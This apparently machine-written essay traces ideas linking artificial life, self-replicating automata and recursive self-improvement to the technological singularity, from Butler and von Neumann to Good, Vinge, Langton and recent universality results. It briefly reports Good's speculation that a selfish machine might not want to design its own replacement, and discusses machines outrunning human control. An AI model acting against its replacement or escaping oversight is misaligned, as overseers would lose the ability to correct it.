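# Artificial life and self-improving systems as routes toward the technological singularity

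## What artificial life, self-improvement and the singularity mean

Artificial life is the study and building of lifelike systems in software, machines or chemistry. The technological singularity is a supposed period when technology, driven by more-than-human intelligence, changes faster than people can foresee or control. Parts of the argument linking the two date from the 1860s. It holds that machines that can copy themselves will evolve, as plants and animals did, and that some of their descendants will become intelligent. These intelligent machines would then redesign themselves faster and faster until people could no longer follow what was happening. In a shorter version without evolution, engineers build an intelligent machine directly, and the machine takes over designing its successors.

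### The terms

Researchers in artificial life try to build lifelike things, whereas biologists mostly take living things apart to see how they work. The computer scientist Christopher Langton set out this approach in *Artificial Life*, the field's founding essay. One example is Tierra, a computer world that the ecologist Tom Ray built in the early 1990s, in which short programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for memory and processor time. Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin describe Tierra in *More Recent Developments*, a chapter of their history of self-replicating machines.

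A replicator is anything that brings about copies of itself, whether a molecule, a program or a machine. A computer virus is a replicator because it makes the infected computer copy it onto other disks. In *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* (1990), J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta d'A. Belin checked the viruses of the 1980s against eight properties of life, among them self-reproduction, a stored self-description and a metabolism (which a virus borrows from its host computer). The viruses had six of the eight but fell short on stability under small changes and the ability to evolve. A random change to a virus's code almost always breaks it, so new strains appeared only when programmers wrote them.

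Evolution requires heredity, variation and selection, so copying alone is not enough. Heredity means that offspring resemble their parents because the parents pass something on. Variation means that offspring also differ a little, in ways they can pass on in turn. Selection means that some variants leave more offspring than others. The American botanist Asa Gray illustrated all three with boats in 1860, in a passage that Taylor and Dorin quote in *Babbage Meets Darwin*. Owners alter their boats from time to time, adding a new rig or a new rudder, which is variation. If boats could breed, a boat with the new rudder would have young with the new rudder, which is heredity. Old boats would wear out or sink, and people would keep the best sort for each use, which is selection. After enough rounds, the original boat would have developed into the scow, the skiff and the sloop.

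Recursive self-improvement is improvement that makes a system better at making further improvements. For example, a programmer who spends a morning improving a code editor speeds up all later work, including later work on the editor. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence that occurs because each system helps build a more capable successor. For instance, one machine might take a year to design the next, which might then take only six months to design a third.

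The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the term "singularity", illustrated it with science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that science-fiction writers who extrapolated carefully had begun to run into an opaque wall across the future, past which they could not say what would happen. Many people now use "singularity" for the intelligence explosion itself, as the philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity*. It is useful to distinguish the explosion, a claim about how machines improve, from the singularity, a claim about what people can foresee and control. Machines could improve explosively for a while and then level off at a point people still understand.

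### Copying and improving

Self-replication makes more of the same thing. Self-improvement makes something better. Either can happen without the other.

A bacterium that divides every twenty minutes has about a billion descendants after ten hours, none of which need be more capable than the first. A chess program that trains by playing against itself becomes a far better player without making copies of itself. Its improvement is plain rather than recursive, because it gets better at chess but not at designing training methods for chess programs.

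Evolution is one way that copying can lead to improvement. Parents make slightly faulty copies of themselves. Most of the faults are harmful or have no effect, but the few useful ones spread, so the lineage improves even though no individual improves itself. This requires no understanding, but it is slow, because each trial takes a generation, and it needs a population large enough to lose many members. Deliberate redesign doesn't need a population, but it does need a designer who can predict, at least roughly, what a change will do.

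Taylor and Dorin point out in *The Next Evolution* that researchers who hope to evolve artificial intelligence want copying with variation, while many of those who want self-copying machines for manufacturing try to prevent evolution, because a factory that evolves may stop doing what its owners built it for.

### How the idea developed

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who had recently read *On the Origin of Species*. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals. He saw the pocket watch as a small descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. In his account, machines are selected for their usefulness to people. He wrote that by giving machines more and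 more power to regulate themselves, "we are ourselves creating our own successors". The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately, and commentators still disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin's theory or criticise it.

Butler recognised that the analogy between machines and living things was weak in one respect, because machines could not reproduce without people. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, he replied that nobody should expect a new class of life to breed the way animals do. He argued that a machine that systematically produces another has a reproductive system of some sort, and that plants reproduce even though some rely on bees for pollination. He compared a complicated machine to a city rather than a single creature, and noted that many different machines may help make it. He still conceded that machines had only the germ of a true reproductive system.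 His idea that the replicator might be a whole industry, even if no single machine in it can copy itself, has lasted better than the satire around it.

Butler had people design the machines. In twentieth-century pulp science fiction, John W. Campbell and others wrote about machines that design better machines, so that machine evolution speeds itself up.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of John von Neumann, the mathematician who had worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could in principle build a copy of itself. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958) recalls a conversation between the two men about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Writers usually credit the phrase to von Neumann, but Ulam's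 sentence only describes what the conversation centred on and does not make clear which man put it that way. The sentence also does not mention intelligent or self-copying machines, and Ulam did not connect the remark to von Neumann's automata.

Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people. Muehlhauser (2012) includes the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments. The statistician I. J. Good explained how this could happen in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), arguing that if a good enough machine were set to design a better one, an "explosion" would follow.

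Good's well-known 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, and expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He was wrong about the date, but today's leading AI systems do run on artificial neural networks.

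The first step of Good's argument is stronger than it may look. If people can just manage to build a machine that designs better than they do, that machine can presumably design things people could not have, which ought to include a machine better than itself. One gap in the argument is that Good compared the machine with any single man, whereas large groups of people design machines over many years. A machine could beat each member of such a group and still not match the group. The other gap is speed. Each new design may be harder to find than the last, in which case the machines would keep improving without an explosion in ability. The outcome depends on whether designing ability grows faster than the difficulty, and Good's definition is not enough to determine this.

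In a less famous remark, Good (1962) noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He also imagined several machines communicating, and said that if they communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. The idea of a single, isolated machine rewriting itself comes more from later retellings than from Good.

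Vinge brought these ideas together under the name *singularity*. In a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes under *Singularity*, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared what would follow to the centre of a black hole. His 1993 paper, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that wake up, networks that wake up together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The list does not include self-copying machines. Vinge expected the event no earlier than 2005 and no later than 2030, a period that has not ended as of 2026. The paper also describes what would happen if the singularity did not occur, which is rare in this literature. Hardware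 progress would level off because nobody could automate the design work it required, and people would have very powerful machines that never woke up.

Vinge noted that von Neumann, in Ulam's report, seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. Both senses are still in use. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity was already here, but placed it on one long exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His usage is somewhat closer than Vinge's to the sense in Ulam's report.

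Artificial life became a field in the years between Vinge's two pieces. About 160 scientists attended the first conference, at Los Alamos in September 1987, and about 340 attended the second in February 1990, according to Larry Yaeger's *Artificial Life II Conference Report* (1990). Langton's reasons for founding the field had to do with biology, and someone can accept them without caring about the singularity. All known life shares one ancestry and one chemistry, so biologists cannot tell which of its features any life must have and which are accidents of history on Earth. Building other examples would help them do so. Langton also distinguished the field from artificial intelligence, whose researchers wanted systems that reach solutions. Artificial life researchers would study a system's continuing behaviour, whether or not it led to a solution.

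Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Belin, a lawyer, predicted that artificial organisms able to reproduce and evolve would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years, and they gave a reason to expect these organisms to evolve quickly. In Darwinian evolution, animals pass on their genes but not what they learn. Through culture, people also hand on what they have learned and improve it on purpose, which took them from the beginnings of language to the moon in perhaps fifty thousand years. Biologists call this inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. The bodies of artificial organisms could evolve in the same way, because their genomes would be stored in a computer in a form that is easy to read and edit. People would do the editing at first, as they already do with the blueprints of cars, and the organisms would take it over as they became more intelligent. Farmer and Belin concluded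 that humanity may be "the first species to create its own successor".

This is Butler's conclusion with a mechanism added. Each generation makes the next and deliberately improves it, so copying and improvement become part of the same process. Farmer and Belin expected hardware to match the raw power of the human brain by about 2025, and pointed out that even a thousandfold error in that estimate would move the date by only twenty years. They were less confident about software, because nobody knew how to make self-copying patterns that could survive small changes and still evolve toward greater complexity. They called this probably the central problem of the field.

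### The chain of claims

Spelled out, the long route from artificial life to the singularity has five links.

1. Universal machinery permits replicators. A machine that can build anything describable in its parts and its instruction language can build itself, if someone gives it its own description.
2. Replicators evolve complexity.
3. Complexity yields intelligence.
4. Intelligence redesigns itself.
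5. Redesign accelerates.

A system can have some of the properties of self-replication, evolution, intelligence, self-improvement and accelerating improvement without the others. The computer viruses of the 1980s copied themselves well but did not evolve. Bacteria have evolved for more than three billion years and become chemically sophisticated, but they have nothing like a brain. People are intelligent, yet they have hardly changed the design of their own brains, working instead on tools and institutions. A chess program that trains itself improves quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so its improvement does not accelerate.

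The short route begins at the fourth link. Good's machine is designed by humans and has no evolved ancestors, so his 1965 argument would hold even if no machine had ever copied itself. Evidence about replicators therefore matters less than enthusiasts and sceptics of artificial life have sometimes supposed. Good's reasoning would not be weakened if digital evolution always stalled at a modest level, and even spectacular success would not show that redesign speeds up.

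Copying still plays a part in the short route. A finished program costs almost nothing to duplicate. Once many copies are in use, their small differences carry over into later versions, and people keep the ones that suit them and drop the rest, designed software is in much the same position as Gray's boats.

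## How a machine can build a copy of itself

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann found a way around a regress that seems to make it impossible for a machine to copy itself. A machine needs a plan of whatever it builds, so to build a copy of itself it would need a plan of itself. Because the plan is part of the machine, it would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann's solution is the main support for the claim that universal machinery permits replicators.

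A simple count also shows the difficulty. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which his colleague Arthur Burks compiled after his death from lectures and an unfinished manuscript, von Neumann (1966) considered a machine that fits in a rectangle of *n* squares on a grid. A full description has to list what is in every square, give the size and position of the rectangle, and put a punctuation mark after each entry. If each entry and each mark takes up at least one square, the description needs at least 2*n* + 12 squares, so it cannot fit inside the machine.

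### One description, two uses

Von Neumann solved this by attaching the description to the machine and using it twice. The machine follows the description as instructions to build a new machine. It also copies the description symbol by symbol, without acting on it, and attaches the copy to the new machine. The description therefore doesn't have to include a description of itself, which avoids the infinite regress.

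A line of English can also produce a copy of itself. *Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows this instruction writes an exact copy of it. The first copy of the quoted words becomes the new instruction, and the second becomes the text for that instruction to copy.

Von Neumann presented the theory in Pasadena on 20 September 1948, in a lecture later published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and gave a fuller version at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts of about a dozen kinds, including girders, switches, muscles that contract, and tools that weld or cut. He thought the choice of parts was a matter of common sense, since a part already as capable as a living organism would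 leave nothing to explain, while starting from atoms would turn the problem into one of chemistry.

The machine has three components. The constructor, A, can build any machine X from a description of it, which von Neumann wrote as φ(X). The copier, B, makes two copies of any description. The controller, C, switches the other two on and off in the right order. Reproduction begins with the combined machine, A + B + C, and its attached description, φ(A + B + C).

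1. C starts B, which uses up the description and makes two new copies.
2. C starts A, which uses up one of the copies and builds a second A + B + C from loose parts.
3. C ties the remaining copy to the new machine and cuts them both loose.

The new machine now has everything the old one started with. The old one has lost its description and cannot repeat the process, but Burks notes that this is easy to fix by having B make three copies instead of two, so that the parent keeps one and both machines can reproduce.

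A and B have to work with any description, and an engineer could design them without thinking about self-copying. A and B receive the description of A + B + C only afterwards, so the argument is not circular. None of the three components can reproduce on its own.

Von Neumann had the machine work from a description instead of inspecting itself as it builds, because inspection could change the machine. To find out what a part is, an inspector has to stimulate it, and this may set off other parts. A description stays the same while the copier reads it. He also suspected that self-inspection would lead to logical paradoxes like those that arise when a definition refers to a list of definitions that includes itself. However, Richard Laing showed in the 1970s that simple automata can reproduce by self-inspection, without a separate description, as *More Recent Developments* reports.

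### What the offspring inherit

A machine that could only copy itself would be of little use, so von Neumann added a further part, D, which can be any machine. If A + B + C receives the description φ(A + B + C + D), it produces A + B + C + D with that description attached. The offspring can reproduce and also do whatever D does.

Now suppose that one element somewhere changes at random. If the change damages the body of A, B or C, the machine usually fails to finish its copy. For example, a faulty C may start the copier at the wrong moment. If the change is in the part of the description that covers A, B or C, the parent still works, but it builds defective offspring that are usually sterile. If the change is in the part that covers D, the parent builds a machine with a modified part, D′, and gives it the altered description. That machine reproduces normally, and all its descendants have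 D′ too. A change to the body of D alone goes no further than the machine it happens to, because the offspring come from the description and not from the parent's body. (Laing's self-inspecting automata can pass on changes of this kind.)

Von Neumann counted inheritable mutation as part of self-reproduction, because otherwise growing crystals would qualify. He also remarked that it would not be difficult to add devices that rewrite the description of D according to the machine's experience. Farmer and Belin predicted this Lamarckian inheritance for artificial organisms almost forty years later.

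James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, after von Neumann had finished the logical design. Living cells use their DNA in the same two ways. Ribosomes and other molecules read genes as instructions for making proteins, which corresponds to A's work. Other enzymes copy the DNA letter by letter, regardless of what it encodes, which corresponds to B's. Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, stresses that von Neumann reached this division by logic, without knowing how cells do it. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had missed the division in 1944, when he described chromosomes as both plan and builder. The biologist Sydney Brenner later pointed out the mistake, in a passage quoted in Luis Rocha's lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*.

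The comparison is inexact. A bacterium grows and splits instead of assembling its offspring from loose parts, so each daughter cell gets working ribosomes along with the DNA. Also, no one has shown that a cell can build every object that can be described in terms of its parts, as A can.

### The 29-state automaton and its successors

The model with floating parts is easy to picture but hard to reason about exactly, and it ignores force and energy. Stanislaw Ulam suggested using a grid instead. The result was a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell updates its state by a fixed rule based on its own state and its neighbours' states. In von Neumann's version, each cell has four neighbours and 29 possible states.

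Sixteen of the states act as wire. A wire cell points in one of four directions, carries one of two kinds of pulse, and is either quiet or excited. Four more states act as junctions, which fire only if every wire pointing into them is excited. One state is blank. The other eight are stages that a blank cell goes through while a train of pulses determines what it will become. For instance, one pulse followed by four steps without a pulse turns a blank cell into a wire pointing right, while four pulses in a row turn it into a junction.

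The machine builds by extending a wire into an empty area and sending pulses along it. It must also be able to erase, because the wire can only reach the middle cell of a three-by-three block by passing through one of the surrounding cells, which may need to be something else in the finished machine. For this reason there are two kinds of pulse, and each turns wires of the other kind blank, so the machine can clear its path as it withdraws.

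Nothing on the grid moves. To shift over by one square, a machine would have to rebuild itself there, which is about as hard as reproducing. Parent machines therefore have to place their offspring where they will not collide.

Von Neumann stopped work on the manuscript in 1953, when he had almost finished designing the tape unit that reads the description. Burks corrected the errors and completed the design. Taylor and Dorin's *From Idea to Reality* cites a 1955 estimate that the machine and its description would take up about 200,000 cells. That was far more than the computers of the time could handle. Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili published the first implementation in 1995, using 32 states instead of von Neumann's 29. Their machine's body has 6,329 cells, its description has 145,315, and one reproduction takes about 63 billion steps. In 2008 William Buckley published a version that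 works with the original 29 states.

Others looked for simpler designs. In 1968 Edgar Codd reduced the number of states to eight by using symmetrical components (Reggia 1998). His machine was still about as complex as a digital computer. In both designs, self-copying was a special case of the ability to build anything.

Langton asked how much of this is needed for self-copying. Researchers had insisted on universal construction to exclude trivial cases, such as a simple rule under which one lit cell on an empty grid soon becomes five separate lit cells. In that case, the rule alone produces the copies. Langton objected that the requirement would also exclude every known organism, and probably the first self-copying molecules. He proposed instead that a replicator must direct its own copying and use its stored information in both of von Neumann's ways, as instructions and as data.

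His loop meets this standard with 86 cells. It is a square ring with a short arm, and its instructions travel around the ring as signals. Six of the signals each lengthen the arm by one cell, and two more make it turn left. Because the ring is square, instructions for one side and one corner are enough, and four trips around the ring build all four sides. Each signal splits in two where the arm leaves the ring. One copy stays in the parent, and the other travels down the arm to be carried out. When the arm closes on itself, signals collide at the new junction and cut the two loops apart, leaving a full set of instructions circulating in the offspring. The whole process takes 151 steps. A colony of loops spreads outwards like a coral reef, with dead loops in the middle that have run out of room and lost their instructions.

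The loop is so small because it gives up universal construction. It can build another loop and nothing else. It has no equivalent of D, so there is no part of its instructions that can change freely while the copying machinery stays intact. Langton showed that copying can be cheap, but his loops have almost nowhere to go by evolution. (Theorists have since worked out more exactly how universality and self-copying are related.)

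### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann wanted self-copying machines mainly because of a puzzle about complexity. Living things have much simpler ancestors, but a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. It seems that any machine must be more complicated than its product, because it has to contain a full plan of the product as well as the means of carrying out the plan. If so, complexity should fall with each generation.

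He concluded that both observations are correct, but on different sides of a size threshold. Below it, machines can only build simpler machines. Above it, they can build machines at least as complex as themselves, and the process "can become explosive". He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but said he had no good estimate and that the number would depend on what counts as a part. He used "complexity" to mean the ability to do difficult things, and admitted that nobody knew how to measure it.

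His design shows how a machine can get past the threshold. A, B and C have a fixed size but can handle descriptions of any length, so once they exist, a more complex descendant requires only a longer or better description. If A + B + C builds A + B + C + D, the offspring has a more complex body than its parent, but the machine did not invent D, because the plan for it was already in the description. Anything really new has to come from a mutation or from outside.

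Langton's loop makes a single threshold harder to defend. A loop of 86 cells builds offspring as complex as itself, which should be impossible below a threshold in the millions. The discrepancy is partly due to Langton adjusting the grid's rules to help his loop, so that each cell does more than each of von Neumann's simple parts does. But the main reason is that von Neumann treated building an equally complex machine and building a more complex one as a single achievement, when they are two. Very small machines can copy themselves without loss, but unlimited growth in complexity needs something like a general constructor with a description that can change. Nobody has found the smallest machine capable of such growth.

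When von Neumann used the word "explosive", he was describing what machines can build at all, which implies nothing about how fast complexity would grow. Good, who described an explosion ten years later, was arguing about what a machine that designs well would go on to do.

### Would evolution take the path?

In *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000), Barry McMullin, who studies artificial life at Dublin City University, argues that von Neumann's real problem was how machines could give rise to more complex machines, and that self-copying was only a means to that end. Rocha reads the Illinois lectures the same way. On this reading, von Neumann found a family of machines that share the same A, B and C, with one machine for each possible D. Mutations in the description lead from one member to another, so there is a path of inheritable steps from simple machines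 to machines of any complexity.

McMullin objects that evolution may not follow this path. Nothing in the design gives a machine with a more complex D more offspring. A larger D takes more parts and a longer description, so unless it helps the machine survive or reproduce, selection should favour machines that lose it. This has happened in a simpler system, the evoloop, which Hiroki Sayama published in 1999. It is a version of Langton's loop that can vary and compete for space. Small evoloops copy themselves faster than large ones and take over.

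McMullin also points out that the grid machine is too fragile to evolve well, since almost any disturbance wrecks it and it cannot repair itself. Von Neumann expected that if an expanding colony ran into other active machines, they would malfunction unpredictably. The coding he sketched for the grid also makes evolution harder. It lists the contents of the cells in a fixed order, so if one entry goes missing, every later cell gets the wrong contents. And since the description also gives the size of the rectangle, no change to a single entry can produce a larger working machine.

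Much of this fragility is specific to the grid, and a different design could avoid it. In the Illinois lectures, von Neumann recommended describing a machine as a list of building steps, so a mutation could add a part by adding a step. He had also studied how to build reliable machines from unreliable components, and he planned later models that included chance. The danger of a fatal mutation also shrinks as machines grow. A, B and C stay the same size, so as D gets larger, a larger share of the random errors in the description fall where they do not stop reproduction.

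The objection about selection is harder to answer, but von Neumann never claimed to have solved that problem. He listed evolution as a separate question and made only a few remarks on it, including that conflicts between machines might drive natural selection under conditions that "may be quite complicated ones". Selection would favour a D that helped the machine carrying it to collect parts or defend its site. Whether selection would keep favouring more complex Ds depends on the surroundings, which the design doesn't specify. Von Neumann had to show that no logical barrier prevents complexity from growing, and one workable design is enough to show that.

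Living things are the best evidence that von Neumann's architecture can lead to greater complexity. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Taylor and Dorin quote, argued that evolution has confirmed von Neumann's ideas, because organisms became more complex by changing and extending their genetic instructions while the basic biochemical machinery stayed the same. But cells also repair themselves, find their own energy and live among competitors, and von Neumann's machine does none of this. The history of life therefore shows that his architecture is compatible with a long growth in complexity, but not how much of that growth is due to the architecture. Experiments with evolving programs can separate the architecture's effect from that of the surrounding conditions, because the experimenter can change those conditions while keeping the copying machinery fixed.

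## Levels of universality and whether any lies above them

Von Neumann's machine can carry out any computation and can also copy itself, but the first ability does not guarantee the second. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved this in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* by designing a cellular automaton that can compute anything a computer can, yet in which no working machine can copy itself. A related question about minds is what a superior intelligence would be better at, if a human brain can already carry out any computation.

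### Computing anything

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary computer with a long tape and a head that reads one square at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. A table lists, for every combination of state and symbol, what the head should write, which state it should enter, and whether it should move left, move right or stay put. Different tables do different jobs, such as adding numbers or sorting lists, but Turing showed that a single table can carry out all the others. The tape of this universal machine holds a coded copy of another machine's table and input, and the universal machine looks up each entry and carries it out. Ordinary computers are universal in the same sense, which is why one computer can run any program, given enough time and memory.

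A very simple system can be universal. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton with a single row of black and white cells. A white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black, and all other cells stay the same. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that Rule 110 was universal, and Matthew Cook proved it.

Cook used gliders, small patterns that travel along the row and change when they collide. He arranged them so that their collisions carry out the steps of a cyclic tag system, a very simple computer. It has a string of Ys and Ns and cycles through a fixed list of words. At each step it deletes the first letter of the string, and if that letter was a Y, it adds the current word to the end. With the right list of words, it can imitate a universal Turing machine. Cook's imitation was exponentially slow, but Turlough Neary and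 Damien Woods later found a much faster one.

Rule 110 has no tape and no head, so someone has to translate the input into a row of cells, let the rule run, and translate the result back. Call the encoder *E*, the decoder *D*, one step of the automaton *F* and one step of the Turing machine *T*. The automaton simulates the machine if

*D*(*F*ⁿ(*E*(*c*))) = *T*ⁿ(*c*)

for every starting tape *c* and every number of steps *n*. (The full definition also lets the automaton take several steps for each step of the machine.)

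The equation alone is too weak, because *E* and *D* might perform the whole computation themselves. In one example from Cotler and colleagues, the automaton leaves the input alone and adds a 1 to a row of 1s at every step. After fifty steps, the decoder counts fifty 1s, runs a universal Turing machine on the input for fifty steps, and outputs the result. The equation holds, but the automaton has only kept a tally. In their other example, the automaton just shifts every cell to the left. The encoder runs the whole computation in advance and writes its stages one after another along the row, and the decoder reads whichever stage has arrived.

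To exclude such cases, the encoder and decoder must be simpler than the computation credited to the automaton. Their running time must stay within a limit that depends only on how much of the Turing machine's tape is in use. The tally decoder exceeds this limit because a computation can run for a very long time on a short tape. The other example fails because the encoder never finishes writing if the computation never ends. Rule 110 meets the requirement. Cotler and colleagues, the first to work out how hard its encoding is, showed that the time needed grows only as a fixed power of the length of tape in use.

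### Three levels

A cellular automaton is locally universal if a universal Turing machine can run in a bounded patch of its grid, with the patch growing as the machine needs more tape. It is globally universal if it can imitate every other cellular automaton with the same number of dimensions, across the whole infinite grid at once. Each cell of the imitated automaton must correspond to a block of cells in the imitating one, with neighbouring cells corresponding to neighbouring blocks. Rule 110 is known to be locally universal. The Game of Life, John Conway's two-dimensional automaton, is universal in both senses.

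Universal self-replication lies between the two. An automaton at this level is locally universal and also supports non-trivial self-copying. Nobody has a complete definition of "non-trivial", so Cotler and colleagues use a minimum requirement. A bounded pattern must go through at least two different stages, and the number of copies doing so must grow without limit. Requiring two stages excludes a stain that merely spreads. The number of copies must also be finite whenever they are counted, which excludes a background that repeats the same pattern forever. Langton's loops meet this minimum even though they are not universal computers.

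The levels form a strict order:

globally universal ⟹ universally self-replicating ⟹ locally universal

Neither implication holds in reverse. Global universality implies self-replication because a globally universal automaton can imitate von Neumann's grid and therefore his self-copying machine. One-dimensional automata need an extra step because von Neumann's grid has two dimensions. The paper changes his machine's building arm so that the offspring appears at exactly the same height as the parent. Both then fit in a strip 2,000 cells high, and each column of the strip can serve as a single cell with 29²⁰⁰⁰ possible states. The argument also assumes that an imitation of a self-copying machine counts as self-copying. The paper treats this as something any sensible definition should include, so the implication depends partly on how self-copying is defined.

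An automaton can support self-replication without being globally universal, as some reversible automata show. A reversible automaton never loses information, so its present state determines its past. Some reversible automata can run a version of von Neumann's self-replicating machine, but none can imitate every automaton with the same number of dimensions, because many automata lose information by turning two different patterns into the same one.

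The other implication, from self-replication to local universality, holds by definition. It took a specially designed automaton to refute the converse, the natural hypothesis that computing power is enough for self-copying.

### A computer that cannot reproduce

The automaton is one-dimensional and has "non-talking heads". Each cell can hold a tape symbol, a Turing machine head and an arrow. A head reads and writes as usual, and when it leaves a cell, it puts an arrow there pointing the way it went. A head's own trail therefore always points towards it. Two rules keep the heads from communicating. Heads that end up side by side stop for good. A head also stops for good if it is about to step onto a cell whose arrow points away from it, because that arrow can't be part of its own trail.

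A single head on a tape without arrows never runs into another head's trail, so it can run any program, and the automaton is locally universal. If there are several heads, each always stays between the starting positions of its two nearest neighbours. Suppose a head travels left towards its neighbour's starting position. If the neighbour is still there, the head stops beside it. If the neighbour has gone further left, the head stops at the left-pointing arrow the neighbour left behind. If the neighbour has come right, the two have already met and stopped.

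A head can still fill the tape with copies of a text, even a full description of itself. But the text is inert, so the copies don't go through the two stages in the minimum requirement. A working copy needs a head, and a head can neither make new heads nor recruit existing ones, so the number of working copies can't exceed a fixed limit.

A program that prints its own source code is called a quine, and the self-copying English instruction in the last section works the same way. Every universal programming language has quines, but Cotler and colleagues argue that universality does not guarantee self-replication, because a quine copies a description but not the machine that reads it. They compare their automaton to a biological system that can read its genes and make proteins but cannot reproduce. The distinction also applies to programs that copy themselves inside a computer, including those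 researchers have found arising in random code. The computer supplies the machinery that runs them, so they only have to copy text.

The non-talking automaton is artificial, since its designers chose rules that make heads stop on contact. Most natural examples of universal automata, such as the Game of Life, are globally universal and so also support self-replication. The non-talking automaton is enough to show that universality doesn't guarantee self-replication, but not how often universal automata fail to support it.

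It is not known whether Rule 110 supports universal self-replication. An October 2025 paper conjectures that it does, which would make it by far the simplest rule known to do so. A proof that Rule 110 is globally universal would settle the question, but that was also an open problem at the time. Cook's gliders run one computer in one place, which falls far short of imitating a whole grid. The paper suggests that an extension of his construction could produce a self-copying machine directly.

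Computing power alone is not enough for life, because a replicator also needs surroundings in which one machine can build another. Cellular automata are idealized models whose grids are infinite and perfectly regular, and in the versions these theorems cover, the cells never make mistakes. Real replicators have to work despite noise, a problem that Cotler and colleagues leave to future work. They point out that protecting the entire grid from errors would not show that the organism could deal with errors itself.

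### Whether minds have a ceiling

In a mathematical sense, there are levels above universality. Turing proved that no ordinary computer can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Mathematicians can define a machine with an "oracle" that supplies the answers, and this machine could solve problems that no ordinary computer can. Nobody has found a physical process that works as an oracle. If there is none, no redesign will let an intelligence compute anything that an ordinary computer could not, given enough time and memory.

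The physicist David Deutsch argues that people have already reached the top level. His book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) describes a "jump to universality", in which a gradually improving system suddenly becomes able to do everything in its domain. Writing is one of his examples. A script with one sign per word needs a new sign for every new word, but an alphabet can spell any word in the language, including words nobody has coined yet. Adding more letters might make spelling easier, but it would not let people write any more words.

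Deutsch thinks human thought has made a jump of this kind, and he calls people universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. His argument covers both hardware and software. On hardware, Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, reasons that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can emulate any other, so "human brains can think anything that AGIs can". An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that thinks as broadly as a person. The only differences are in speed and memory, which he says technology can equalise. On software, he follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing explanations and criticising them. Deutsch concludes that every thinking being must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way.

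The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In a passage of *The Beginning of Infinity* quoted in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch replies that if the brain lacks only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He argues similarly that if mathematical insight depended on a particular piece of brain tissue, a device that sent the same signals could replace it.

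The hardware argument is strong if brains are universal computers and can draw on outside memory. But universal hardware is not enough to produce explanations, because it also needs the right program. A computer from 1990 is universal, and nobody has given it such a program. The conclusion therefore depends on the software argument, which is philosophy rather than a theorem.

In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel pressed Deutsch on this point. More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, and Patel asked whether they could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that with so many people, the obstacle could not be hardware. He said they lack software, meaning the knowledge and culture they would need, and perhaps the wish to acquire it. He even guessed that an ape's brain could be programmed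 with a human mind through intricate changes to its neurons. Patel found it simpler to suppose that people differ in cognitive power, and cited the similar IQ scores of identical twins raised apart. Deutsch suggested that some unidentified feature of how parents treat children might explain the similarity. Such replies can answer almost any example of someone failing to understand something, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against his claim that people are universal explainers.

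In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram argues for a ceiling on computational sophistication without relying on any theory of explanation. He treats every process that follows definite rules as a computation, whether it takes place in a computer, a brain or a flowing liquid. His principle of computational equivalence holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. He writes that there is "just one highest level of computational sophistication", and holds that it takes very little to reach it. Brains cannot exceed that level, because they are physical processes like any other.

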